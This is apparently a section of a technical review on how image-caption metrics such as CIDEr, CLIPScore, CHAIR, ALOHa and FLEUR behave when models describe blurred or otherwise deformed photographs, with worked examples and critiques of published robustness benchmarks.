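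All four metrics score the dog caption higher than the kitten caption. ROUGE-L and SPICE also score "an animal on a table" higher than the kitten caption, even though the vaguer caption omits the species and the colour. METEOR scores the caption with the invented cup higher than the one that harmlessly omits the wood, and ROUGE-L scores the caption with the wrong animal higher than the one with the invented cup.

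More reference captions would raise the score of a caption that says "kitten" where the existing reference says "cat", if another writer had used "kitten". A wrong caption could still score well, because "a dog on a table" shares most of its words with "a cat on a table".

### Captions of the wrong length

Current vision-language models often write several sentences about an image that a COCO annotator described in one. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) measured how this affects the scores. They ran several open models from 2023 and 2024 on the COCO test images, once with the prompt "Briefly describe the image" and once with each model's default prompt, which invites a longer answer. They also scored human captions by comparing one of each image's five captions, chosen at random, with the other four.

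The table shows some of their results. CLIPScore compares the caption with the image itself. The last column is the CIDEr-D length penalty, calculated here for a caption of the model's average length and a reference of 10.5 words.

| Source of captions | Prompt | Average words | CIDEr | CLIPScore | Length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, fine-tuned on COCO | – | 9.6 | 146.0 | 0.782 | 0.99 |
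| InstructBLIP | Brief | 10.2 | 142.2 | 0.786 | 1.00 |
| InstructBLIP | Default | 43.3 | 2.8 | 0.828 | Almost 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Brief | 14.5 | 69.6 | 0.785 | 0.80 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Default | 49.5 | 0.3 | 0.813 | Almost 0 |
| Llama 3.2 | Brief | 22.2 | 46.0 | 0.827 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.2 | Default | 31.4 | 30.5 | 0.832 | 0.002 |
| People | – | 10.4 | 87.6 | 0.782 | 1.00 |

Changing the prompt lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on the same images from 69.6 to 0.3. METEOR fell only from 28.0 to 23.0, and CLIPScore rose slightly.

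The human captions scored 87.6 on CIDEr, far below BLIP-2's 146.0, although their CLIPScores were equal. Length cannot explain the gap, because both sets of captions had about ten words each. BLIP-2 had learned from COCO captions to write typical ones, which are closer to the references than most individual people's captions are. Vedantam and colleagues intended CIDEr to work this way, but it means that a higher score need not indicate a better description.

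The COCO style covers more than length. Chen and colleagues told their writers not to begin with "There is", not to give people names, and not to describe what might have happened before or after. A model that opens every caption with "The image shows" adds three words that are unlikely to match the references. If the rest of the caption is as long as the reference, the length penalty alone lowers its CIDEr-D score by 12%.

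### Where the collapse comes from

The length penalty accounts for LLaVA-1.5's near-zero score. Dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2021), in *CIDEr-R*, report that COCO references average 10.5 words, with a standard deviation of 2.2. A caption of 14.5 words is four words longer than the average reference, and one of 49.5 words is 39 words longer:

$$e^{-4^2/72} \approx 0.80 \qquad\qquad e^{-39^2/72} \approx 7 \times 10^{-10}$$

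The shorter caption keeps four fifths of its score, and the longer one keeps less than a billionth.

Without this penalty, the score would fall much less. Suppose a caption of 49 different words contains a whole ten-word reference, and all words have the same weight. The extra words then lower the cosine similarity for single words from 1 to $\sqrt{10/49}$, or 0.45.

The penalty applies to each caption separately, so a model's average caption length does not determine its score. Llama 3.2 averaged 31.4 words, a length at which the penalty multiplies a caption's score by 0.002, yet it scored 30.5, probably because its captions varied in length. If 30% had ten words and the rest about 41, the average would still be 31.4, but the model would keep about 30% of the score it would get if all its captions were short. IDEFICS-3 averaged 123.6 words with its default prompt and still scored 8.3, which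 is possible only if some of its captions were short. For such models, CIDEr mostly measures how often their captions are short.

Dos Santos and colleagues trained models to maximise CIDEr-D on Portuguese image descriptions from Instagram, which averaged 37.8 words and varied widely in length. The models learned to repeat words to reach the expected length, and one caption mentioned "casas" (houses) six times. Their alternative, CIDEr-R, makes the length penalty relative to the length of the reference and adds a separate penalty for repetition. Even with their preferred settings, a caption of 49.5 words would keep only about 6% of its score before the repetition penalty.

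### Effects on a paired test

A deformation can change the length of a caption without removing any content. Suppose a model writes a ten-word caption for a clean image, the same length as the reference. For a slightly blurred copy, it writes the same caption and adds "in a blurry and grainy photograph". The six extra words lower CIDEr-D's length-penalty factor from 1 to 0.61. The score falls by at least 39%, although the caption describes the scene as well as before and also mentions the blur.

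The score can also rise when the caption loses content. Suppose the model correctly describes the clean photograph as "a gray cat sits on a wooden table next to a window in a sunny kitchen". Blur then hides the background, and the model writes only "a gray cat sits on a wooden table". BLEU-4 rises from 0.44 to 1, and the CIDEr-D length penalty improves from 0.41 to 1, because the reference never mentioned the window or the kitchen.

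Human ratings from the 2015 COCO challenge suggest that this affects more than isolated examples. Anderson and colleagues compared metric scores with people's ratings for the 15 competing systems and the human captions. Systems whose captions people found more detailed tended to score lower on BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L (correlations of −0.63 and −0.55). CIDEr and METEOR scores showed no clear relation to detail. Anderson and colleagues conclude that only SPICE rewards detail, but its correlation of 0.46 narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

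When a model's clean score is close to zero, the test cannot measure a loss. If a deformation left LLaVA-1.5 unable to use the image, its CIDEr score with the default prompt could fall by no more than 0.3 points. Expressing the drop as a percentage doesn't help, because so few captions contribute to the score. In a test set of 5,000 images, 21 captions scoring 70 and the rest scoring zero would give an average of 0.3. If blur led to shorter captions, the score could even rise many times over, since the same model scored 69.6 when prompted to be brief.

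### When word overlap is informative

These failures are worst when captions differ in style from the references. For short captions in the COCO style, the metrics are still useful. Sarto and colleagues evaluated ten specialised captioning models from 2015 to 2023, which all wrote about nine or ten words per image. From the oldest model to BLIP-2, CIDEr rose from 97.2 to 146.0 and CLIPScore rose from 0.715 to 0.782. Most of the models ranked in the same order on both metrics.

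In the 2015 challenge, word-overlap metrics also correlated better with correctness than with overall quality. CIDEr had a correlation of 0.43 with the share of captions that people rated at least as good as a human caption, and 0.81 with ratings of correctness. The corresponding figures were 0.53 and 0.86 for METEOR, and 0.05 and 0.58 for BLEU-4. SPICE correlated strongly with both, at 0.88 and 0.89. Correctness matters more for a robustness test, but these correlations compare different systems on the same images, not one system on clean and damaged images.

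A paired test also keeps the model and the prompt the same, which is an advantage. If a model always uses slightly unusual wording, it loses points on both the clean and the deformed image, and the difference between the two scores can still reflect a change in content. This works only if the clean score is well above zero and the caption style stays stable under deformation. Researchers can easily check the style by reporting the average caption length at every severity. Asking for brief captions helps with both conditions but does not guarantee a good match with the references, since Llama 3.2 still averaged 22.2 words with the brief prompt.

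Average scores over many images are also more reliable than scores for single captions. On individual captions from the Flickr 8K dataset, Anderson and colleagues found a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.45 for SPICE, 0.44 for CIDEr, 0.42 for METEOR and 0.14 for BLEU-4, compared with 0.73 between human raters. A large fall in average CIDEr, with caption length unchanged, is therefore reasonable evidence that a model describes deformed images less well, whereas the same fall on one photograph may only mean that the model wrote "kitten" instead of "cat".

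## Caption metrics that check the image or its objects

Some metrics compare a caption with the image itself or with a list of the objects in it, and others have a language model grade the caption. They depend less on wording than metrics that count shared words. Most are better at catching a caption that mentions something absent than one that leaves out something present, and a blurred photograph can cause either error.

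### CLIPScore and PAC-S

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text, that learned from 400 million captioned images from the web. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moved the embeddings of matching images and captions closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used this to score captions without references. For an image embedding $v$ and a caption embedding $c$,

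$$\mathrm{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \cdot \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

In practice the cosines ran from about 0 to 0.4, so multiplying them by 2.5 gives scores from roughly 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.30, for example, becomes a score of 0.75.

A variant, RefCLIPScore, also uses reference captions. It takes the harmonic mean of the CLIPScore and the highest cosine between the caption and any reference. If these are 0.75 and 0.90, RefCLIPScore is 0.82. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values, so a caption has to match both the image and at least one reference to score well.

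CLIPScore had a rank correlation of 51.2 (out of 100) with expert ratings of Flickr8k captions, higher than SPICE and CIDEr. RefCLIPScore reached 53.0.

PAC-S keeps the cosine similarity but retrains CLIP on cleaner data. In *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training*, Sarto, Moratelli and colleagues (2024) use one model to generate an extra caption for each training image and another to generate an extra image for each caption. They treat both as additional matches during training. PAC-S had a correlation of 54.3 with the same Flickr8k ratings.

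CLIPScore and PAC-S respond more to which objects a caption names than to whether it describes them correctly. In *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023) turned VQAv2 questions and answers into sentences such as "The color of the grass is brown". They paired each true sentence with one built from a model's wrong answer. Over 38,383 pairs, CLIPScore failed to rank the true sentence higher in 46.34% of cases and PAC-S in 46.84%, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. People failed on 15.4% of a sample of 2,000 pairs.

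In one example, "The color of the grass is giraffe" scored 0.736 on a rescaled CLIPScore, while the true sentence scored 0.405. A caption that calls the gray cat brown may therefore score no lower. Scores do fall when a caption omits whole objects. Sentences naming three objects in the image averaged 0.561, and those naming one averaged 0.449.

### Which image to score against

A paired test involves two images, so a researcher who uses CLIPScore has to choose between them. Let $c$ be the caption for the clean image $I$, $c'$ the caption for the deformed image $I'$, and $S$ the score. Scoring each caption against its own image gives the difference

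$$S(c,I) - S(c',I') = \big[S(c,I) - S(c',I)\big] + \big[S(c',I) - S(c',I')\big]$$

The first bracket measures how much worse the new caption describes the original scene, which is the purpose of the test. The second measures how the deformation affects the metric's own encoder. Suppose the model writes "a gray cat sits on a wooden table" for both the clean and the blurred image, but the caption's cosine similarity with the image falls from 0.30 to 0.26. The score then drops from 0.75 to 0.65.

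Deformations do affect CLIP's embeddings. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, a study of small models under blur, cites earlier work showing that the embeddings of different images become more alike. That work is *Mint*, by Bao, Deng and He (2025). They measured how far apart CLIP places different classes of image:

$$V_{\text{inter}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C} \lVert \bar z_k - \bar z \rVert^2$$

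where $C$ is the number of classes, $\bar z_k$ the average embedding of class $k$, and $\bar z$ the average over all images. They tested 15 deformations at five severities and found that this spread shrank as severity rose. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, its correlation with classification accuracy over 76 settings was 0.98.

Their explanation is that the encoder also records the damage. In a simplified model with two classes, the spread approaches

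$$\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + d_{\text{irr}} + s^2\left(\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + d_{\text{noise}}\right)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the signal that separates the classes, $d_{\text{irr}}$ is irrelevant content such as background, $s$ is the severity, and $\delta$ and $d_{\text{noise}}$ are the systematic and random parts of the damage. CLIP scales every embedding to the same length, so the more of that length the damage takes up, the less remains for $\mu$. A deformed image would then shift the score and also narrow the gap between the scores of a right caption and a wrong one.

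CLIP also classifies images less accurately when they are degraded. According to *BATCLIP* (2024), one version of CLIP classified 90.1% of the clean images in CIFAR-10 correctly but only 37.92% under the strongest Gaussian noise, and most types of degradation noticeably reduced accuracy even at the lowest severity. *Understanding the Vulnerability of CLIP to Image Compression* (2023) reports lower precision on JPEG-compressed images for every CLIP encoder tested.

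Similarity scores can also rise when an image is degraded. In *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024), the similarity between an image and its text rose as the researchers blended in random noise, up to a mix of roughly half noise. *Objectness Similarity* (2025) reports that when the objects in a scene were blurred one at a time, a CLIP-based score sometimes rose or barely changed until four were blurred. The error from using the deformed image can therefore go in either direction, so a researcher cannot correct for it by subtracting a constant.

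A metric may also miss a captioning model's errors when the two share an encoder. LLaVA-1.5, for example, uses a version of CLIP. If blur causes CLIP to encode the cat like a dog, the model may write "dog" and the metric may give that caption a high score.

Scoring both captions against the clean image removes the second bracket. The main exception is a deformation, such as mirroring, that changes which captions are correct.

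### CHAIR and hallucinated objects

CHAIR checks a caption against a list of the objects in the image. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined two rates:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The caption "A gray cat sits on a wooden table next to a cup" mentions three objects. If the image has no cup, $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/3 for this caption, and the whole caption counts as hallucinated in $\mathrm{CHAIR}_s$. Lower scores are better for both metrics.

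The software looks only for COCO's 80 object categories and maps synonyms to them, such as "player" to "person". It counts an object as present if COCO's annotators labelled it or a reference caption mentions it. Both sources are necessary because caption writers leave out many objects that the annotators labelled, but also use "table" for coffee tables, when the annotators labelled only dining tables.

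Rohrbach's team tested captioning models of the time and found a hallucinated object in 7.4% to 17.7% of captions on the standard COCO test. Training a model to maximise CIDEr often made it hallucinate more. It raised the TopDown model's CIDEr score from 107.6 to 117.2, but also raised the share of its captions with a hallucinated object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

Word-overlap scores tracked these errors weakly. For three models, the correlation between a caption's score and the absence of hallucinated objects was 0.19 to 0.26 for CIDEr, 0.17 to 0.24 for METEOR and 0.22 to 0.32 for SPICE. Even at 0.32, the score accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. The correlations are low partly because a continuous score cannot correlate perfectly with a rare yes-or-no event. But the scores can also misrank individual captions. For a photograph of a woman on a phone, a caption that added a non-existent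 bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, while a correct caption scored 0.54.

### What a hallucination rate leaves out

"An animal indoors" mentions none of the 80 objects, so it cannot contain a hallucinated one and passes CHAIR, although it omits the cat, the table, the colour and the wood. Rohrbach and colleagues produced a similar case when they blocked TopDown from naming absent objects. It had described one picture as a cat lying on the ground with a frisbee, when the picture showed a frisbee but no cat. The restricted version wrote "A black and white animal laying on the ground", which avoids the hallucination but also omits the frisbee.

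A deformation could even lower the hallucination rate. In the 2018 captions, hallucinated objects tended to appear late, at about the sixth word of nine, so if blur makes a model write shorter captions, they may end before a hallucinated object appears. Rohrbach's team found no clear link between average caption length and hallucination, but they compared different models rather than one model's captions for clean and blurred images.

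The natural complement is object recall, also called coverage:

$$\mathrm{Recall} = \frac{\text{objects in the image that the caption mentions}}{\text{all objects in the image}}$$

Both *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) and *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) report recall alongside CHAIR. If the photograph contains a cat and a table, the caption "an animal indoors" has a recall of zero. "A cat on a table" has full recall because the measure doesn't count details such as colour or material.

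Looser content checks miss much more. Erol counted a COCO caption as correct if it shared a single content word of at least three letters with the reference, so "a dog on a table" would count as a correct description of the cat. SmolVLM2, with 500 million parameters, scored 92.2% and Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion, scored 91.0%, although Qwen led by 7.8 points on VQAv2. Erol warns against taking these scores to mean that the two models' captions are equally good.

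### ALOHa

A metric that uses a fixed list of 80 object categories misses invented objects outside the list, such as a violin. *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed list with a language model, which extracts the visible objects from the caption and from the reference captions. An object detector adds the objects it finds in the image to the reference objects. After software cleans up the two sets of objects, a text-embedding model measures how similar each caption object is to each reference object, and an algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity.

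Each object's score is its similarity to its match, so "wolf" for "dog" lowers the score less than "potato" for "dog". The caption gets the lowest of these scores, so that several correct objects cannot make up for an invented one.

On 400 test captions that experts had labelled for hallucinations, ALOHa reached an average precision of 48.6, compared with 36.9 for CHAIR and 40.1 for CLIPScore. Average precision measures how well a metric separates captions with hallucinations from those without, and always giving the more common verdict would have scored 33.8. ALOHa correctly identified the hallucinated object in only 20.3% of the captions with errors, compared with 6.7% for CHAIR. Some of those errors were wrong verbs or relations, which neither metric is designed to find.

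ALOHa's clean-up step is lenient towards vague captions by design. If the reference mentions a white shirt, "shirt" gets full credit. If the caption says "there may be a Frisbee", the method drops the Frisbee from the caption's list so that it cannot lower the score. This is fair to a cautious caption, but a model that hedges about everything when images are blurred would get a better hallucination score than one that makes definite claims. Like CHAIR, ALOHa doesn't measure omissions, because it takes the lowest score among the objects the caption mentions.

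### Language models as graders: CLAIR and FLEUR

*CLAIR* (Chan, Petryk and colleagues, 2023) relies entirely on a language model to score captions. The model receives the caption and the references, but not the image, and rates from 0 to 100 how likely it is that both describe the same image. It also gives a reason for its score.

With GPT-3.5 as the grader, CLAIR's correlation with the Flickr8k expert ratings is only slightly higher than that of SPICE, at 0.483 against 0.449. The CLAIR team originally reported 0.616, but Lee, Park and Kang (2024), in *FLEUR*, found that the team had calculated the correlation differently, and they obtained the lower figure by recalculating it from the published results.

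A grader without the image cannot verify details that the references omit. One caption for a photograph of a surfer mentioned black clothing, while the references mentioned only a blue surfboard. CLAIR gave the caption 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, partly because of the colour. FLEUR, which uses the image, gave it 0.80 and confirmed the black clothing.

FLEUR passes the image and the caption to LLaVA-1.5-13B and asks for a score between 0.0, for a caption that does not describe the image at all, and 1.0, for one that describes it accurately and clearly. Models tend to repeat a few favourite numbers, which produces many ties. FLEUR therefore uses the probabilities of all ten digits at each of the two decimal places:

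$$\mathrm{FLEUR} = \sum_{j=1}^{2} 10^{-j} \sum_{i=0}^{9} i\; p(i,j)$$

where $p(i,j)$ is the probability of digit $i$ at place $j$. In the paper's example, the model's written answer was 0.85 and the smoothed score was 0.81. Smoothing raised the correlation with the Flickr8k expert ratings from 34.9 to 53.0.

LLaVA's image encoder is a version of CLIP, so FLEUR should also receive the clean image. FLEUR may also give higher scores to text in LLaVA's own style. It scored LLaVA's short descriptions 0.1 higher on average than human captions, but those descriptions were often more detailed, and Lee's team could not separate the effect of style from that of detail.

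Neither prompt covers whether the caption is complete. "An animal indoors" is accurate and clear, and could well describe the same image as the references, even though it is incomplete. Chan's team compared CLAIR with human ratings of how well sets of captions covered the content of the references. When CLAIR used GPT-3.5, the correlation was 0.195, close to the 0.225 between human raters but too weak to show whether a particular caption left something out.

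### One wrong word: the FOIL test

Researchers often compare these metrics on FOIL, a dataset that pairs COCO captions with copies made wrong by changing one noun, such as "motorcycle" to "bicycle". A metric succeeds on a pair if it scores the original caption higher, so guessing would succeed half the time. The first column of figures comes from the survey by Sarto and colleagues. The second comes from Hessel and colleagues, except for CLAIR, where it comes from Lee and colleagues.

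| Metric | Compares the caption with | One reference or none | Four references |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | References | 66.2% | 82.6% |
| SPICE | References | 75.5% | 86.1% |
| CLAIR | References | 81.4% | 93.6% |
| CIDEr | References | 85.7% | 90.6% |
| CLIPScore | Image | 87.2% | – |
| PAC-S | Image | 89.9% | – |
| FLEUR | Image | 96.8% | – |

The image-based metrics lead in the first column, but the other metrics are at a disadvantage there because they have only one reference caption. With four references, CIDEr and CLAIR both beat CLIPScore. COCO has five captions per image, so a robustness study that uses it would normally be closer to the second column.

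FLEUR's 96.8% is impressive, but FOIL tests only one kind of error. The two captions in each pair are equally long and detailed, and the wrong one always names something that is not in the image. FOIL has no pairs like "a gray cat on a wooden table" and "an animal indoors", so a metric could get every pair right and still give those two captions the same score. CHAIR is close to such a metric. It reached 92.5% on FOIL in the ALOHa study, well above ALOHa's average precision of 61.4, because FOIL swaps the same COCO objects that CHAIR looks up. On a similar test with objects from outside COCO, CHAIR fell to 58.3 and ALOHa scored 69.5.

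The wrong captions may also be unusually easy to spot. Ahmadi and Agrawal argue that swapping words produces sentences unlike those that models write. CLIPScore's success rate was 87.2% on FOIL but about 54% on their pairs, whose errors came from a model's answers. That comparison did not include FLEUR.

Finally, FOIL records only which caption scored higher, but a robustness test needs the size of the difference. A metric passes FOIL whether it lowers the score for a wrong animal by 0.01 or by 0.5.

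### Precision and coverage for long captions

A long caption gives a model more room to invent things, and readers expect it to leave less out. Several recent metrics measure the two errors separately. *CAPability* (2025) sorts each annotated element of an image into one of three groups, according to whether the caption describes it correctly, describes it wrongly or does not mention it. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *CAPEval*, use the same three verdicts on much longer checklists, drawn from detailed human descriptions of 300 images. From the numbers of correct, wrong and unmentioned items they calculate

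$$\text{Coverage} = 100 \cdot \frac{N_{\text{correct}} + N_{\text{wrong}}}{N_{\text{correct}} + N_{\text{wrong}} + N_{\text{unmentioned}}} \qquad \text{Precision} = 100 \cdot \frac{N_{\text{correct}}}{N_{\text{correct}} + N_{\text{wrong}}}$$

Coverage therefore includes facts that the caption gets wrong. The checklist for the cat photograph might have five items: the animal is a cat, it is gray, there is a table, the table is wooden, and the animal sits on it. The report's table compares these measures with the object-based ones.

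| Caption | CHAIR, share of objects | Object recall | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gray cat sits on a wooden table next to a cup | 1/3 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| A gray dog sits on a wooden table | 1/2 | 50% | 100 | 80 |
| A cat on a table | 0 | 100% | 60 | 100 |
| An animal indoors | No objects to count | 0% | 0 | Undefined |

Multiplying coverage by precision and dividing by 100 gives the share of the checklist that the caption gets right. This share is 80 for the dog caption and 60 for "a cat on a table", so a combined score would rank the dog caption higher even though it names the wrong animal.

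The first row shows a gap in CAPEval. Liu and colleagues describe precision as the reliability of all the caption's claims, but the formula counts only claims about checklist items. An invented cup is not on the list, so it does not lower precision. A robustness study that uses such a checklist still needs a separate count of hallucinated objects.

Liu's team found that coverage and precision did not rise and fall together. Among open models, coverage ranged from 41.2 to 68.5 and precision from 45.1 to 86.1. The smallest InternVL3.5 model, with one billion parameters, had higher coverage than the eight-billion-parameter version (48.3 against 46.5), but its statements were less reliable. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received only text. Judging from text alone is safer here than in CLAIR because the checklists are far more detailed than COCO captions.

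*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) warns against using CAPability's check for mentioned objects to measure hallucination. The check measures only coverage, so it favours longer captions, which mention more of the target objects even if they also contain invented details. The paper pairs the check with a separate precision score.

Another way to measure coverage is to have a language model answer questions about the image from the caption alone, as in *CapProbe* (2026). If blurring the image makes the captioning model leave out the cat, the language model no longer has the information to identify the animal on the table. It can still guess, so the score needs a baseline without any caption, just as VQA needs one without the image. The absolute scores also depend on which language model answers the questions.

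Other recent metrics separate the errors less clearly. *SPECS* (2025) adapts CLIP so that a correct extra detail, such as the fringed edges of a blanket, raises the score slightly and a wrong object lowers it, but it still combines both in one score. *VELA* (2025) rates long captions separately for descriptiveness, relevance and fluency, using both the image and human references.

*Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) reports that the later parts of long captions often become generic instead of containing more hallucinations. A hallucination rate would not detect this, even on clean images. If deformation made captions turn generic sooner, the rate could stay flat while the captions lost most of their detail.

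## What caption scores do when the image is deformed

Experiments differ on how far caption scores fall when an image is deformed. In one of the earliest, zoom blur cut a model's CIDEr score by two thirds. In a later benchmark, the average caption score fell by only 2.4 points out of 100 between slight and severe damage. The two experiments used different models, images and metrics, so the gap does not mean that newer models describe damaged photographs better.

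### COCO captions under 17 deformations

Qiu and colleagues began in 2022 with two new captioning models, BLIP and GRIT, and added three later ones before publishing the final version of their study in 2024. They deformed COCO photographs in 17 ways: four kinds each of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, plus stylisation, which repaints a photograph in the style of another picture. Each deformation had five levels of severity, which made 85 settings. The reference captions mostly stayed valid, since ten people who checked altered image-text pairs judged that 99% of them still matched.

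Zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving quickly towards the scene, lowered both original models' scores the most, and frosted-glass blur lowered them the least. The table shows BLIP's scores and the drops calculated from them.

| Metric | Clean | Glass blur | Zoom blur | Loss under zoom blur | Average loss, all 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 78.9 | 77.5 | 55.9 | 29% | 11% |
| ROUGE-L | 60.0 | 58.8 | 40.5 | 33% | 12% |
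| METEOR | 31.0 | 30.1 | 17.0 | 45% | 17% |
| BLEU-4 | 39.7 | 38.4 | 16.1 | 59% | 22% |
| CIDEr | 133.3 | 128.1 | 45.9 | 66% | 26% |

The paper itself reports larger average losses for BLIP and GRIT, such as 30.1% for BLIP on CIDEr. Its average scores match the sum of the 17 scores divided by 18, which makes them too low.

This slip affects the comparison with the later models, LLaVA, Mini-GPT4 and BLIP-2, for which the paper reports ROUGE-L. The printed losses are 16.8% for BLIP and 14.2% for GRIT, against 8.5% to 11.2% for the later models, which therefore look clearly more robust. With the right divisor, BLIP loses 11.9% and GRIT 9.1%, and the later models' advantage disappears. The clean scores of LLaVA (68.6) and Mini-GPT4 (71.1) are also surprisingly high for chat models, which Sarto and colleagues found tend to write captions unlike COCO's.

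### Does CIDEr detect more damage?

CIDEr fell furthest, which Qiu and colleagues take as a sign that it is an informative metric for robustness. But a metric can also fall further simply because bad captions score closer to zero on it. Common words such as "a" and "on" keep BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L well above zero even when a caption describes the wrong scene, while CIDEr gives these words less weight and can drop close to zero.

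BLIP's scores suggest that the scale explains most of the difference. CIDEr and ROUGE-L rank the 17 deformations in almost the same order. Only fog and speckle noise swap places, and pixelation and stylisation tie on ROUGE-L but differ by 0.1 on CIDEr. GRIT's two rankings are also nearly identical.

The relation between CIDEr and ROUGE-L is also close to a straight line. A line through BLIP's scores on clean and zoom-blurred images predicts CIDEr from ROUGE-L to within six points for each of the other 16 deformations. If extended, the line reaches a CIDEr of zero at a ROUGE-L of about 30. Treating 30 as the bottom of the ROUGE-L scale raises the average ROUGE-L loss from 12% to 24%, close to CIDEr's 26%.

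The number of images a metric needs to detect damage depends on how large its average drop is compared with how much the drop varies from image to image. If CIDEr falls by 35 points with a standard deviation of 70, and ROUGE-L by 7 points with a standard deviation of 14, both need the same number of images to show that the drop is real. Qiu and colleagues report only averages over thousands of captions, so their results show that CIDEr changes more, but not whether it can detect damage with fewer images.

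### R-Bench: captions and questions side by side

*R-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) tested 20 models on multiple-choice questions, free-answer VQA and captioning, with 495 items per task. Its 33 deformations arise at different stages between the scene and the model, and include bad lighting, a shaking or obstructed camera, sensor noise, compression, lost data blocks, faulty decoding and poor enhancement. For some of the deformations at the scene or the camera, a robot took a good photograph and then a second one of the same view with, for example, something blocking the lens.

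Severity has three levels, based on how people perceive the damage. At the low level, people can barely notice it. At the middle level, it visibly changes the content but does not affect their understanding of the image. At the high level, it can mislead them about details such as the number of people in the picture.

Li and colleagues argue that BLEU, CIDEr and SPICE penalise complete answers from advanced models, so they use a language model to score the captions instead. According to the benchmark's code page, Q-Future's *R-Bench*, the captioning prompt asks for a description of the image "in general". GPT-3.5, which does not receive the image, then compares the caption with each point in the reference and gives 0 for no match, 1 for a partial match and 2 for a complete or almost complete one.

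The table shows scores at low and high severity on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages cover all 20 models.

| Model | Multiple choice | VQA | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.818 → 0.739 | 0.718 → 0.690 | 0.424 → 0.400 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.453 → 0.476 | 0.553 → 0.565 | 0.328 → 0.356 |
| Average of 20 models | 0.631 → 0.567 | 0.596 → 0.583 | 0.385 → 0.361 |
| Change in the average | −10% | −2% | −6% |

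Caption scores fell less than multiple-choice scores, and scores for free-form VQA answers fell least. So whatever limits the drop in caption scores also affects one-phrase VQA answers, which GPT-3.5 grades on the same three-step scale.

Li and colleagues instead conclude that damage does more harm as the output becomes more complex, because models score highest on multiple choice and lowest on captions. But this ranking compares score levels across three tasks that are scored differently. Even for an undamaged photograph, a caption may score 0.4 simply because a general description covers fewer than half of the reference points. The drops in score from low to high severity don't support the conclusion either.

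A newer model shows the same pattern. *Robust-R1* (2025) presents a small model trained to reason about image damage, and also tests a version without the reasoning. As the damage went from low to high severity, the version without reasoning fell from 0.659 to 0.476 on multiple choice, but its VQA score fell only from 0.491 to 0.486 and its caption score from about 0.29 to 0.276.

### Different photographs at each severity

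InstructBLIP scored higher at high severity than at low severity on all three tasks. Li and colleagues noticed similar rises in other models and suggest that some damage may help a model extract features. A simpler explanation is that the benchmark uses different photographs at each severity level.

In the sample record on Q-Future's page, a question comes with one clean image, one damaged image and a single severity. The multiple-choice scores also fit this design. For most models, they match whole numbers of correct answers out of 170 questions at low severity, 161 at medium and 164 at high, or 495 in total. The Robust-R1 scores fit the same three groups.

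R-Bench pairs each damaged image with a clean copy, but its low-severity and high-severity groups contain different photographs. If those in the high-severity group are easier to describe, the effect of the extra damage may not show in the scores. Averaging over 20 models does not help, because all of them received the same photographs. Comparing clean and damaged copies within each group would remove the problem.

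InstructBLIP's results hint that its captions did get worse. R-Bench has a second score that also takes into account how similar a model's outputs for the clean and damaged images are. On captions, this score fell from 0.234 to 0.206 while the ordinary score rose.

The columns of the multiple-choice results may also be mixed up in six of the 20 rows, including GPT-4o's, because the fractions in those rows fit the three groups in a different order. All six rows decline steadily as printed, but not when sorted by group. Sorting them would reduce GPT-4o's fall from 7.9 points to 4.3, and the average fall from 6.4 points to 5.1. Even the printed 7.9-point fall is only 1.7 times its standard error, since each group has about 165 questions. The 18-point fall of the Robust-R1 version is more than three times its standard error, so it is much harder to attribute to chance.

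### Captioning under noise: metrics that disagree

*Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions* (Velayuthan and Tavakkoli, September 2025) compared eight open captioning and vision-language models using the word-overlap metrics and a sentence similarity score, which compares numerical representations of the caption and the reference. Even on 1,000 clean Flickr photographs, the best model depended on the metric. BLIP-2 led on BLEU-1, SmolVLM on CIDEr, and a version of LLaVA on sentence similarity.

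Their results for damaged images are easy to misread because their table gives a different model for each level of noise. SmolVLM's BLEU-1 falls from 0.489 on clean images to 0.380 under weak Gaussian noise, while BLIP-2's falls from 0.677 to 0.481 under strong Gaussian noise. Comparing only the noisy scores would suggest that stronger noise helps. The only safe comparison is between the same model's scores on damaged and clean images, and the table below gives four of these comparisons.

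| Model and damage | BLEU-1 | CIDEr | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, strong Gaussian noise | −29% | −71% | −27% |
| BLIP-2, strong adversarial damage | −16% | −47% | −40% |
| LLaVA (Vicuna version), strong defocus blur | −21% | −81% | −64% |
| LLaVA (Vicuna version), medium snow | −28% | −74% | −37% |

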